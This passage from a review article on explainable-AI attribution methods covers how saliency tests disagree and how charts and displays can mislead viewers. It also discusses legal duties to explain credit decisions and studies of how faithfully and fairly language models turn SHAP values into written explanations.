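| Guided Backpropagation | almost none on standard tasks, visible on redesigned ones | worse | strong | nearly perfect |
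| LRP | small | – | strong | – |
| Grad-CAM | large | – | – | credits impossible regions |

None of these methods does well in every test applied to it. The experiments used different networks and images, so we can't calculate a rate of agreement from the table, but it shows that a developer could justify almost any choice of method by picking the right test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) observes that methods which fail the randomisation test had performed very well on other measures. According to Sarpong and Commey, even evaluations on the same benchmark have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

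Some of this disagreement is expected because the tests measure different things. Deletion measures how one model responds to damaged inputs, ROAR measures how much information is left in a dataset, and randomisation checks whether an explanation depends on learned weights. Baer and colleagues add that widely used removal tests don't separate an explanation's correctness from its compactness and completeness. Disagreement between versions of one test, such as the three columns of the infidelity table, is more worrying. Song and colleagues cite FRIES, a 2025 framework by Bora and colleagues for estimating how inconsistent a saliency metric is, and recommend reporting a map's smoothness along with its ROAR score.

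### Tests for language models

ROAR is hard to transfer to language models because it requires retraining so many networks. Testing eighteen methods at five levels of removal on three datasets, with five runs each, requires training 1,350 networks. Comparisons of attribution methods for language models have mostly removed text from the prompt without retraining, and the amount removed affects the result. For example, the MExGen tests removed at most a fifth of the text and the ProxySPEX tests removed about half, so their results for SHAP can't be compared directly.

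Planted answers are easier to arrange in text. The hidden instructions in the ContextCite experiments are one example. If a researcher inserts an instruction and the model follows it, the researcher has good reason to think the instruction caused the response. But an instruction that determines the whole response is an unusually strong and isolated cause. Finding it is weak evidence that ContextCite can explain an answer that draws on five sentences, or on facts the model learned in training.

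### Conclusions that hold across tests

The flaw in Grad-CAM is the best established of these findings because it follows from the method's formula. Rao and colleagues demonstrated it on networks where the highlighted region could not have affected the prediction, so the result can't be an artifact of the metric or removal procedure. A developer therefore can't conclude from a highlighted region that the network used it, though this doesn't mean that every Grad-CAM map is wrong.

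Single-pixel scores from the gradient and Integrated Gradients were also a poor guide to which regions matter in three tests: ROAR, the test with blurred patches and the grids with normal connections. All three tests involve regions or favour clumped maps, so they don't show that the scores are wrong for individual pixels. Integrated Gradients did much better on the grids after smoothing or at a later layer, which suggests that the problem is the unit being scored more than the formula.

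Guided Backpropagation's maps can depend on the model, as the redesigned tasks of Yona and Greenfeld show. But a convincing map of an ordinary photograph is still no evidence of what the network has learned, because an untrained network can produce the same map. Deng and colleagues cite a proof by Nie and colleagues that the method essentially recovers the input image. Adebayo and colleagues say this result holds under certain conditions, including random weights.

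The main evidence for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad still comes from ROAR. Showing that their lead is not due only to the shape of the areas they remove would require comparing them with random patches of the same size and compactness.

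## How can a picture or chart distort an attribution?

Two displays of the same correct attribution can lead people to different conclusions. This problem is easiest to measure for images, where an attribution contains too many numbers to print.

### Invisible pixels

The 2019 visualization paper by Sundararajan and colleagues uses a photograph of a fireboat spraying water. A network labelled it "fireboat", and the researchers explained the prediction using Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. They first drew the positive attributions by giving the pixel with the highest attribution the maximum brightness, 255, and dimming the others in proportion. In the resulting picture, the water jets on the left are bright, while the jets on the right and the boat are dark.

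The Integrated Gradients picture of the fireboat looks much like one that shows only the 500 strongest pixels, which carry just 7.7% of the total attribution. The rest is spread over so many pixels that each is too dim to see, so a viewer might conclude that the network ignored the boat. Other images and methods also spread attribution widely. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, it took about 150,000 of a million pixels to cover 80% of the total.

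The researchers also calculated how dim these pixels are. If we rank the fireboat's positive pixels from strongest to weakest and include just enough to cover 75% of the attribution, the strongest has about 25 times the attribution of the last. The last pixel therefore gets a brightness of about 10, which looks black. Clipping extreme values at the 99th percentile reduces the ratio from 25 to 5 and raises the last pixel's brightness to about 50, which is visible. However, the strongest pixel was originally five times the limit, so two pixels whose attributions differ by a factor of five can now look equally bright.

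### Four principles that conflict

Sundararajan and colleagues propose four principles for drawing attributions. Coverage is their own addition, and the other three are standard in visualization or computer vision. Each has a cost:

| Principle | Requirement | How to achieve it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical integrity | brightness matches the size of the attribution | scale all values linearly | weak pixels that together carry most of the attribution |
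| Coverage | most of the attribution is visible | clip the highest values | differences among the strongest pixels |
| Morphological clarity | highlighted areas have clear shapes | fill small holes and delete stray specks | small features that the network uses |
| Layer separation | both the photograph and the attribution are visible | draw outlines, or let the viewer switch between the two | differences within an outlined area |

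Graphical integrity is always approximate, because people do not perceive brightness linearly. Cleaning up a picture for morphological clarity is riskier. If a network relies on a texture that looks like noise, the cleaned-up picture would show tidy shapes that misrepresent what the network uses. The researchers therefore recommend a separate control for the clean-up.

One program draws outlines by grouping neighbouring highlighted pixels into regions, adding up the attribution in each region and keeping the regions with the highest totals. A large region with weak attribution can therefore outrank a small one with strong attribution, so the outlines may leave out a small haemorrhage.

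The designer also has to decide how to handle negative attributions. In the fireboat picture, they always occur next to positive ones, probably because the network detects edges and the two sides of an edge get opposite signs. Showing them in a second colour mostly adds clutter. In other pictures, a whole object may count against the predicted class, and leaving out the negative attributions would hide that evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest showing experts both signs first and dropping the negatives only if they turn out to be redundant. Drawing absolute values is riskier, because it makes evidence against a prediction look like evidence for it.

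### Which display do doctors prefer?

To test the principles, the researchers asked five ophthalmologists to compare displays of the same attributions. Two of the five assessed each image. Each doctor first graded a retinal photograph for diabetic retinopathy, then chose which of two side-by-side displays better supported their assessment.

Only the first comparison favoured the plain version, largely because the clipped version also highlighted irrelevant regions, though the plain version more often missed important features. In that comparison, the researchers clipped at the 95th percentile, a lower limit than for the fireboat, and concluded that they had probably clipped too much.

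The second comparison tested the clipped version against outlines on 51 images. Doctors preferred the outlines by about two to one, even though the outlines missed features more often. In 31 of the 36 judgements that went against the outlines, the doctor cited a missed feature. The clean-up step had probably deleted some small features. The study did not compare outlines with the plain version, so it doesn't show which of the three displays doctors like best.

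The study also measured preference rather than the accuracy of diagnoses. When a doctor calls a highlighted region irrelevant, the network may be at fault rather than the display. In one retinal photograph, the clipped version highlighted a notch that is not a sign of disease. The researchers suspect that some makes of camera had produced more images of certain grades of the disease, so the network had learned to use the notch as a clue. For the display, they suggest a slider that lets viewers choose how much of the attribution to see.

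### Masks, contours and heatmaps

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) compared three ways of drawing Grad-CAM maps that differ in how much detail they show: a mask that shows only the pixels above a threshold, contour lines like those for height on a hiking map, and a heatmap. Participants judged whether the map matched an object in the photograph.

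The type of display affected participants' answers, which suggests that people use the extra quantities in contours and heatmaps. Participants accepted maps more readily when most values were either very high or very low. They were also more willing to accept a map that covered too much than one that covered too little, so a designer could probably make a network look better by lowering a mask's threshold to highlight a larger area.

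A map that closely matches an object looks plausible, but it doesn't show what the network predicted. In an example from the paper, a map covers most of a beagle while the network predicts "grass", and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the network had recognised the dog. This is one reason to print the predicted class and its score beside the map, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

### Highlighted words

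Designers usually highlight words in a text instead of printing a number beside each one, and the type of highlighting matters. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by study design, with help from a language model. The interface showed the model's attention weights as background colour, as the darkness of the text or as a bar under each word. A fourth version had no highlighting.

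The experts rated the bars least helpful, although bars would be the textbook choice because people can compare lengths more precisely than shades. On a five-point scale, bars averaged between 1.57 and 1.75, depending on the type of article, while background colour reached 2.58 for systematic reviews. Bars also scored highest on a questionnaire about effort and frustration. A likely reason is that someone skimming an abstract needs to find the important words quickly and has little use for their exact weights.

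Participants rated none of the highlighting as very helpful, whereas they gave the model's predicted probability an average rating above 4. Part of the problem may be the attention weights behind the highlighting. Carvallo and colleagues averaged them over all heads in the last layer, and such averages are an unreliable guide to what a model used. With only five participants and no comparison with another attribution method, the study can't show whether the display or the weights caused the lower ratings.

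### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

For tabular data, designers mostly choose between three charts. Each can show our applicant's Shapley values, which are 6 for lateness, 6 for debt and −4 for years in the job. The baseline score is 0 and her score is 8.

- **Bar chart.** Three bars start from a common zero line. Two point one way with a length of 6, and one points the other way with a length of 4.
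- **Waterfall plot.** Each bar starts where the previous one ended. SHAP's version begins with the smallest contribution, so the running total goes from 0 to −4, then to 2 and finally to 8.
- **Force plot.** All the contributions form a single strip. The positive ones fill the part from −4 to 8 and the negative one fills the part from 8 to 12, so the two meet at her score.

The waterfall and force plots show that the contributions add up to the prediction, which the reader of a bar chart has to work out. But they can also mislead. The 2 in the waterfall looks like the score of an applicant with only her job and her debt, but the model gives that applicant −4. Only the first and last totals are certain to be real predictions. In the force plot, the baseline of 0 falls in the middle of a positive segment, where nothing starts or ends.

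*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the extra information helps. Across two experiments, 546 people saw charts explaining how 12 features contributed to the predicted price of a house in Boston. They answered questions about the size and sign of each contribution and whether the contributions add up. The researchers expected participants, especially experienced users, to do better with the more elaborate charts.

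Bar charts and waterfall plots did equally well, even though some questions were about the property that waterfall plots emphasise. Force plots seemed to do worse. Neither result depended on participants' skills or experience. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts because they are simpler.

### When a clearer chart lowers trust

A chart that shows a model is unfair should make people trust that model less. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 818 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning. The study's model approved or refused loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. On test data, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each participant saw seven scenarios, including one that compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different decisions.

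In the first part of the study, 438 participants each saw one of six displays. The researchers used the same feature order and contribution values throughout, so that the displays differed as little as possible in anything but design. The table gives the average scores:

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
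| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (a coloured table) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Response curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, though the correlation was weak (−0.28) and accounts for only about 8% of the variation in trust. A statistical analysis suggests that this is almost entirely because they noticed more bias, and people who noticed more bias trusted the model less. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

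Comprehension was much higher for the four displays that state each feature's contribution than for the two that leave the user to infer it. The test questions were about the size and direction of contributions, which favoured the displays that print the answers. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that designers of response curves never meant them to show feature importance, so the low scores don't prove that response curves are bad for their intended purpose.

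Three further experiments changed one thing at a time. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add explicit values to the response curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Keep the unfair model but use a display that makes bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

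In the second row, trust rose for a good reason, since the fairer model had to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. The third row compares two displays that differed mainly in complexity. One added response curves when the user hovered over a feature, and the other removed the axes. More troublingly, people trusted the model more with the more complex display, although they understood the model almost equally well with either and it was just as unfair.

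These effects are small compared with the effect of self-interest. Participants trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more if they thought it would give them a loan or would be right to refuse them. The unfairness was also unusually easy to spot. Bias against women is widely discussed, and some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. People might miss a bias in any of these charts if it came through an input that didn't look discriminatory.

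### Features, signs and baselines

The designer of any chart has to decide how many features to show. If the lender's chart shows only the two largest contributions, our applicant sees 6 and 6 and may wonder why her score is 8 and not 12. A bar for "all other features" would fix this. With hundreds of features, the omitted ones may together outweigh those shown, like the dim pixels of the fireboat. Some participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for end users, suggested showing only a ranking, with the scores on demand, or letting users hide features below a cut-off they choose. In our example, a ranking would have to put either lateness or debt first, although they are tied.

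A chart can also hide a contribution's sign. If it showed absolute values, our applicant's bars would be 6, 6 and 4, and her years in the job would look like a reason for her high score instead of something that lowered it. Using colour for the sign helps only if people know what the colours mean, and among popular tools, SHAP's charts use red for positive contributions while ELI5 uses it for negative ones. Participants in the study by Kaufman and colleagues found SHAP's colours counterintuitive. Red for "raises the score" makes sense to a lender who is scoring risk, but not to an applicant looking at her chance of approval.

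The baseline is the easiest element to leave out. A designer can draw a bar chart without it, even though changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a contribution. Waterfall and force plots print a "base value", but that may not be enough. When Kaufman and colleagues asked participants which elements had helped them understand the model, 52 named the base value as unhelpful and 16 as helpful, while 31 named colour as unhelpful and 186 as helpful. A label such as "compared with the average accepted applicant" would tell a lay reader who the applicant is being compared with, which "base value" does not.

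Designers can also show how uncertain an attribution is. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) tested two ways to do this, a chart of each attribution's full distribution and a plain "±" figure for lay users. In pilot studies, people selected for their ability to read graphs trusted the system more when they saw the distributions. The main study, which gave lay users the "±" figure, did not find this effect. The researchers suggest that the mathematical detail may have impressed the pilot participants. If so, an error bar could increase trust even when it shows that the attribution is unreliable.

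### Reading more into a chart than it contains

People can form false beliefs from an accurate, well-labelled chart because they fill in what it leaves out. The nine interviews about credit-card limits showed that this happens, but not how often. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested it with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning.

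The participants saw explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body-mass index. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was correct. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second, so the right answer to the second was always "cannot infer".

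One explanation was a bar chart of global feature importance. It showed how much the model relied on each measurement overall, but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the prediction. 68% of participants correctly answered the question about how much the model relied on the measurements. The other question was about a statement of the form "increasing one's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk". Most participants judged this statement true or false, and they were more confident than those who recognized that the chart didn't contain enough information to tell.

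The pattern was similar for the other explanations:

| Explanation | Correct on what it contained |
|---|---|
| Decision surface (a map of predictions as two features vary) | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself, as a formula or a tree | 50% |

Participants did best on the second kind of statement when they saw counterfactuals, but only 39% of their answers were correct, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. They did significantly worse with the decision surface and the importance chart, although they found these the easiest to understand. People who correctly read what the explanations contained were no better at noticing what was missing, and neither were people who scored higher on a test of reading graphs.

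The chart may not have caused all of these errors. Many people know that a high body-mass index raises the risk of diabetes, so they may have answered from general knowledge. Survey participants may also be reluctant to choose "cannot infer". They chose it 1.9 times out of eight on average, though it was the correct answer four times. But real users also bring general knowledge to a chart, and a loan applicant who already believes that debt is always bad will interpret her chart in light of that belief.

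Designers can put a warning beside a chart, but they can't list everything the chart leaves out. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose adding a second explanation that covers what people are most likely to get wrong about the first. For example, an attribution might show that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, and he might conclude that lowering his cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual beside it could show that a small drop in blood pressure combined with more exercise would change the prediction. The attribution in turn corrects the impression that blood pressure and exercise matter most. The researchers have not yet tested such pairs on users, and they warn that two explanations may overload people who could have handled one.

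## How can an attribution be put into words for the person affected?

An applicant who is refused a loan usually wants to know why, in plain words, and the law often entitles her to an answer. An attribution can supply material for that answer, but someone has to turn its numbers into sentences.

### What the law requires

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU Court of Justice, concerns a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile-phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had automatically scored her as not creditworthy. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her did not explain the refusal. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her indicated very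 good credit standing.

A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value the customer had received for each factor, and the scores the company had produced with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that the customer could check the answer.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on its ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

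The Court adds that it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An attribution doesn't contain this information, so the company would have to run the model again with the altered data.

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* creates a similar right for decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring. People seriously affected by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's summary of the 2026 amendments, reports that they keep this general date and postpone only certain duties and types of system. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the original proposal, which delayed Chapter III of the Act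 until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this type. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but Chapter III contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear whether an applicant can rely on the right before December 2027.

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific main reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary suggests choosing the reasons by comparing her points on each factor with the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results.

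None of these rules prescribes an attribution method. They govern what the company must tell a person and leave the calculation to the company.

### From scores to reasons

Suppose the lender refuses our applicant because her score of 8 is above its limit of 5. Even with her Shapley values of (6, 6, −4) for lateness, debt and years in the job, it has several decisions to make before it can write to her:

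- Whom to compare her with. Against a baseline of zeros, her year in the job counts in her favour. Against someone with no late payments, no debt and five years in the job, it becomes the main reason for the refusal.
- How many reasons to give, and in what order, since lateness and debt are tied.
- Whether to include features that helped her. If the lender picks the three largest contributions regardless of sign, one of its "reasons" for refusing her is a point in her favour.
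- How to describe a joint effect. Her debt raised her score only because she was also late. A letter that lists lateness and debt as two separate reasons hides this.

A harder problem is that an attribution explains how a prediction differs from the baseline, while the decision depends on how the prediction compares with the limit. If the baseline is an average applicant with a score of 20, the attributions for our applicant's score of 8 add up to −12, and all of them may be negative. She still fails because her score is above the limit of 5, but the table contains no reason for the failure.

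### How a language model writes the explanation

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, automated the writing. Their SHAPstories are narratives that GPT-4 wrote from SHAP values. GPT-4 did not make the predictions it described, so this differs from asking a language model to explain its own output. The prompt had four parts:

1. A description of the dataset, its features and what the model predicts.
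2. An explanation of SHAP values, along with the predicted class and whether the prediction was correct.
3. An instruction to write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made this prediction. The story had to use the features with the largest absolute SHAP values and end with a summary.
4. A table with each feature's value and SHAP value.

The language model needs the feature values because it can't infer from a SHAP value of 6 for lateness that the applicant was two months late. Later versions of the prompt also include averages, so that the model can compare her with other people.

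A narrative usually contains more than the table. A letter to our applicant might read, "Your two months of late payments raised your risk score, because people who pay late often struggle with later bills." We can check the first half against the table. The language model added the second half as an assumption, and nothing in the table shows that the lender's model works that way. Several data scientists who reviewed SHAPstories objected to such additions, and one described a narrative as "postulating beyond the facts".

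### Why 93.2% is a measure of plausibility

Martens and colleagues recruited 66 people online and had each of them read two SHAPstories. Participants answered yes or no to whether each story was a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction, and 93.2% of the answers were yes. Martens and colleagues write at one point that people found the stories "more convincing", but participants saw no competing explanation, so the survey can't show that narratives are more convincing than charts.

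It can't show that the stories were faithful either. Participants saw a list of the applicant's features but no SHAP values, so they couldn't tell whether a story exaggerated the effect of one feature or reversed the effect of another. They could only judge whether it sounded plausible, which is what the prompt had asked for. Among 36 data scientists who did see the SHAP values, a smaller share, 77.8%, answered yes, although their training may also have made them more critical.

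The paper's sample story about a refused loan shows that fluent text can still contain an error. It describes the applicant as living in "their own house", but the table of features lists the housing as rented.

Another of the surveys used credit decisions to test comprehension. Each of the 68 participants answered questions about some applicants using a story and about others using a SHAP plot. Asked to choose the sentence that best summarised the reasons for an assessment, 83.8% were right with a story and 33.8% with a plot. This question favoured the stories, because the prompt had told GPT-4 to end each one with a summary. Asked how the decision would change if two features rose or fell, 64.7% were right with a story and 48.5% with a plot. But an attribution isn't enough to answer that question, so some of the correct answers may have come from general knowledge. When participants had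 to match a statement to the story or plot, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

### Checking a text against its table

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed an automatic check of whether a narrative matches its attribution table. A second language model reads the narrative without seeing the table and records the rank, sign and value that the narrative conveys for each feature it mentions. An ordinary program then compares these with the table.

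We can apply the same check to a letter based on our applicant's attribution of (6, 5, −4), which compares her with someone who is one month late, owes one month's income and has a new job. Suppose the letter reads, "The main reason was your debt of three months' income. Your two months of late payments also raised your score, and so did your single year in the job."

| Feature | Rank: letter, table | Effect on the score: letter, table | Value: letter, table |
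|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness | 2, 1 | raised, raised | 2, 2 |
| Debt | 1, 2 | raised, raised | 3, 3 |
| Years in the job | 3, 3 | raised, lowered | 1, 1 |
| **Correct** | **1 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **3 of 3** |

Swapping two features counts as two rank errors, so rank accuracy looks worse than the other measures. The 2024 paper leaves a value out of the calculation if the text doesn't mention it.

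The check depends on the second model reading accurately. To test this, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values before generating 60 narratives, and the check flagged all 60. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives that people had written from correct tables. Seven of those eight contained a mistake or an ambiguous phrase, and the other was a false alarm. But a shuffled table usually produces several errors at once, so the shuffling test doesn't show that the check would catch a single wrong sign.

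The same study measured how often four language models and a group of human writers made errors, using data on football awards, credit risk and school results. The ranges below cover four repetitions with 60 narratives each.

| Writer | Rank errors | Sign errors | Value errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5–9.6% | 1.3–1.7% | 1.3–3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.2–12.1% | 1.2–1.7% | 1.6–1.8% |
| Mistral Large | 13.3–16.2% | 0.4–1.7% | 1.1–1.9% |
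| Llama 3 70B | 17.1–18.0% | 3.8% | 0–0.6% |
| People | 3.4–6.4% | 2.5–2.9% | 4.6–6.7% |

These results came from a detailed prompt that told the models to convey each feature's rank and sign. With a minimal prompt, rank accuracy fell from 82–93% to 64–80%.

### When the table contradicts common sense

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also gave the models tables in which they had reversed the order of the features and flipped every sign. In one such table, scoring goals lowered a football team's chance of an award. A faithful narrative would have reported this, however odd it seemed. The models instead restored the original sign for 15% to 31% of the features, whereas with ordinary tables they made sign errors on at most 4%. In the school data, they most often restored the sign for past class failures, where the flipped version was perhaps the hardest to justify.

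These tables were artificial, but a real model can also use a feature in an unexpected way. A narrative that "corrects" the effect hides this from the applicant and the lender.

### Sending the text back for correction

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system that finds and corrects errors automatically. One language model writes a narrative, and another extracts the ranks, signs and values from it. A program then reports which features have which type of error, and the first model revises the text.

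They started with 100 narratives by an older DeepSeek model, 31 of which contained at least one error. This overstates the usual rate, because they had generated four sets and deliberately kept the worst. Still, errors add up over a whole text. On average, these narratives had 90.0% of the ranks, 95.8% of the signs and 99.0% of the values right, yet almost a third of the people affected would have received an incorrect explanation.

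In the best of 25 combinations of language model and system design, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced the number of unfaithful narratives from 30 to 3 in two revisions. (The count began at 30, not 31, because the extraction varies slightly between runs.) But the same extraction step both guides the revisions and measures the result. Sometimes the writer only made the wording easier to extract, for example by calling a feature "the second most impactful factor". This may also help a human reader, but it doesn't correct a false statement. He and Martens did not look for errors that the extraction had missed, because the 2024 tests had found none.

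Adding another language model to improve the text's flow undid most of the gain. After two revisions, 25 to 28 of the narratives were unfaithful, and rank accuracy was lower than at the start. The added model's suggestions often made the narratives less faithful by grouping similar features together, which changed their order, or by reversing an effect to match common sense.

### Do some groups get worse explanations?

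Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested whether the quality of a narrative depends on who receives it. From each of four datasets, covering German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese pupils and American law students, they took 100 people whom a model had classified unfavourably. The models had not used protected attributes such as sex, race, age or health. Five language models then explained each decision using the three features with the largest absolute SHAP values.

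Each language model wrote narratives under three conditions: the prompt disclosed the person's protected attributes, withheld them, or disclosed them with one changed, for instance by presenting a woman's profile as a man's. If changing only the stated attribute changes the narrative, that attribute is the cause. Any differences between groups that remain when the prompt withholds the attributes must come from the other features.

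The researchers compared faithfulness, coverage (which features a narrative mentions) and tone (measured by counting positive and negative words). They counted significant differences between groups and between conditions.

| Measure | Significant differences | Main cause | What removed most of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 19 | feature values that are more common in one group | a more faithful language model |
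| Coverage | 34 | the protected attribute in the prompt | withholding the attribute |
| Tone | 6 | the protected attribute in the prompt | withholding the attribute |

The counts overstate the number of separate problems. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured law-school applicants that gender and race had played no role, the same sentence counted as a mention of gender, a mention of race and a rise in the overall share of protected attributes.

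All 19 differences in faithfulness came from the three less faithful models. GPT-4o mini got only 71% of signs right, compared with 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most sign errors presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated more experience as better. Women had one to five years of experience more often than men did, so the model described the effect of the most important feature correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men. This gap arose even though the model made the same error for men with that amount of experience.

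In a third of the student cases, all three features in the prompt counted in the student's favour, yet the language model had to explain why the student needed remedial classes. Two of the models invented reasons, telling students who had failed no classes that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". The mismatch between features and decision probably comes from the gap between baseline and limit described above. The researchers assigned remedial classes to any student with a predicted risk of failure above 10%, and a risk can be well below the baseline and still exceed that limit. A better writer would avoid the false statement, but could not find a reason for the decision among those three features.

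Even the most faithful model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed differences in coverage. It added its non-discrimination statement for 38% of non-white law-school applicants and 12% of white ones. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%. The statement is true, but it used up part of each narrative's 250-word limit. Non-white applicants' narratives mentioned 15% of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race, and 28% when it didn't.

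Other additions were false. GPT-4o mini mentioned health for 28% of students in poor health and 2% of those in good health. In nearly half of these cases, it wrote that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used it. Tone differed less. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4.1's explanations averaged 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls, and relabelling the girls as boys lowered their average to 0.36.

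Withholding protected attributes removed most differences in coverage and tone but not in faithfulness, and it sometimes made faithfulness worse. For women in the Saudi data, GPT-4o mini's value accuracy fell from 96% to 84%. Only the two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant differences between groups without the attributes in the prompt. With 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences. It also used a single prompt and didn't ask any applicants to read the narratives, so we don't know whether the differences between groups affect what people understand or whether they contest a decision.

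Those two models were also the most expensive of the five. A bank that wants to keep customer data on its own computers may have to use a smaller model, and the smaller models in this study wrote less faithful explanations.

### A faithful text can repeat a faulty table

All these checks assume that the attribution table is correct. If the table misrepresents the lender's model, a narrative that matches the table repeats the error in a form that sounds more trustworthy. For example, the model might ignore one of two identical columns while the attribution method divides the credit equally between them. A letter naming both columns as reasons would pass every check on rank, sign and value, although one of them had no effect on the decision.

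The check also can't detect an unsuitable baseline. Letters based on the two baselines above would give our applicant opposite accounts of her year in the job. Both could score 100%, because the program compares each letter with its own table.

The check also doesn't cover everything in a letter. Van den Bulck and colleagues give an example of a narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that passed with full marks. It explained the refusal of a 48-month loan and advised the applicant that "the most impactful step" would be to request a much shorter loan. The table showed that the length of the loan had contributed most to the predicted risk, but not that shortening it would help most.

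## Do attributions help people to understand a model and decide with it?

Suppose a lender shows its loan officers an attribution beside each applicant's score. The attributions might make the officers feel that they understand the model, help them predict how it will score the next applicant, or help them make better lending decisions. Any one of these effects can occur without the others. An officer who feels that she understands the model can still be wrong about the next score, and an officer who predicts every score correctly can lend no better than before, because knowing what the model will do doesn't tell her when it is wrong.

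Researchers measure each outcome differently. They use questionnaires to ask people how satisfied they are or how much they trust the model. To measure understanding, they often use forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output without seeing it. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. In experiments on decisions, people see the model's advice before giving a final answer, which researchers compare with the truth.

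### Does a more faithful attribution improve understanding?

Baer and colleagues tested this with 200 people and a task in which general knowledge was useless. Each participant saw a series of curves and predicted whether a simulated classifier would put each one in Class A or Class B. Each curve had 200 points and drifted up and down at random. The researchers had added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) 30 points wide somewhere along it. The random drift produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye. A heatmap over the curve showed where to look, but not whether the feature there was a peak or a valley.

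The researchers made some heatmaps less faithful by shifting the highlighted region sideways until it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. Participants predicted the classifier's answer for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 without it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Average accuracy without feedback | Participants who named the right rule |
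|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The result for 85% is inconclusive, because the data fit anything from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers ruled out a further drop of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%, and they suggest the harm levels off below some threshold. But accuracy was already close to guessing at 70%, so it had little room to fall.

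Most of the benefit was gone at 70% overlap, when the highlight was only nine points from its correct position on a 200-point curve. Many real saliency maps are less precise than that.

With fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, and many of the others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. The less faithful heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who did well, instead of making everyone slightly worse. Even a correct heatmap showed participants only where the evidence was, so they still had to work out what to look for there. When the researchers asked what pattern the classifier used, 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured regions and not the curve underneath.

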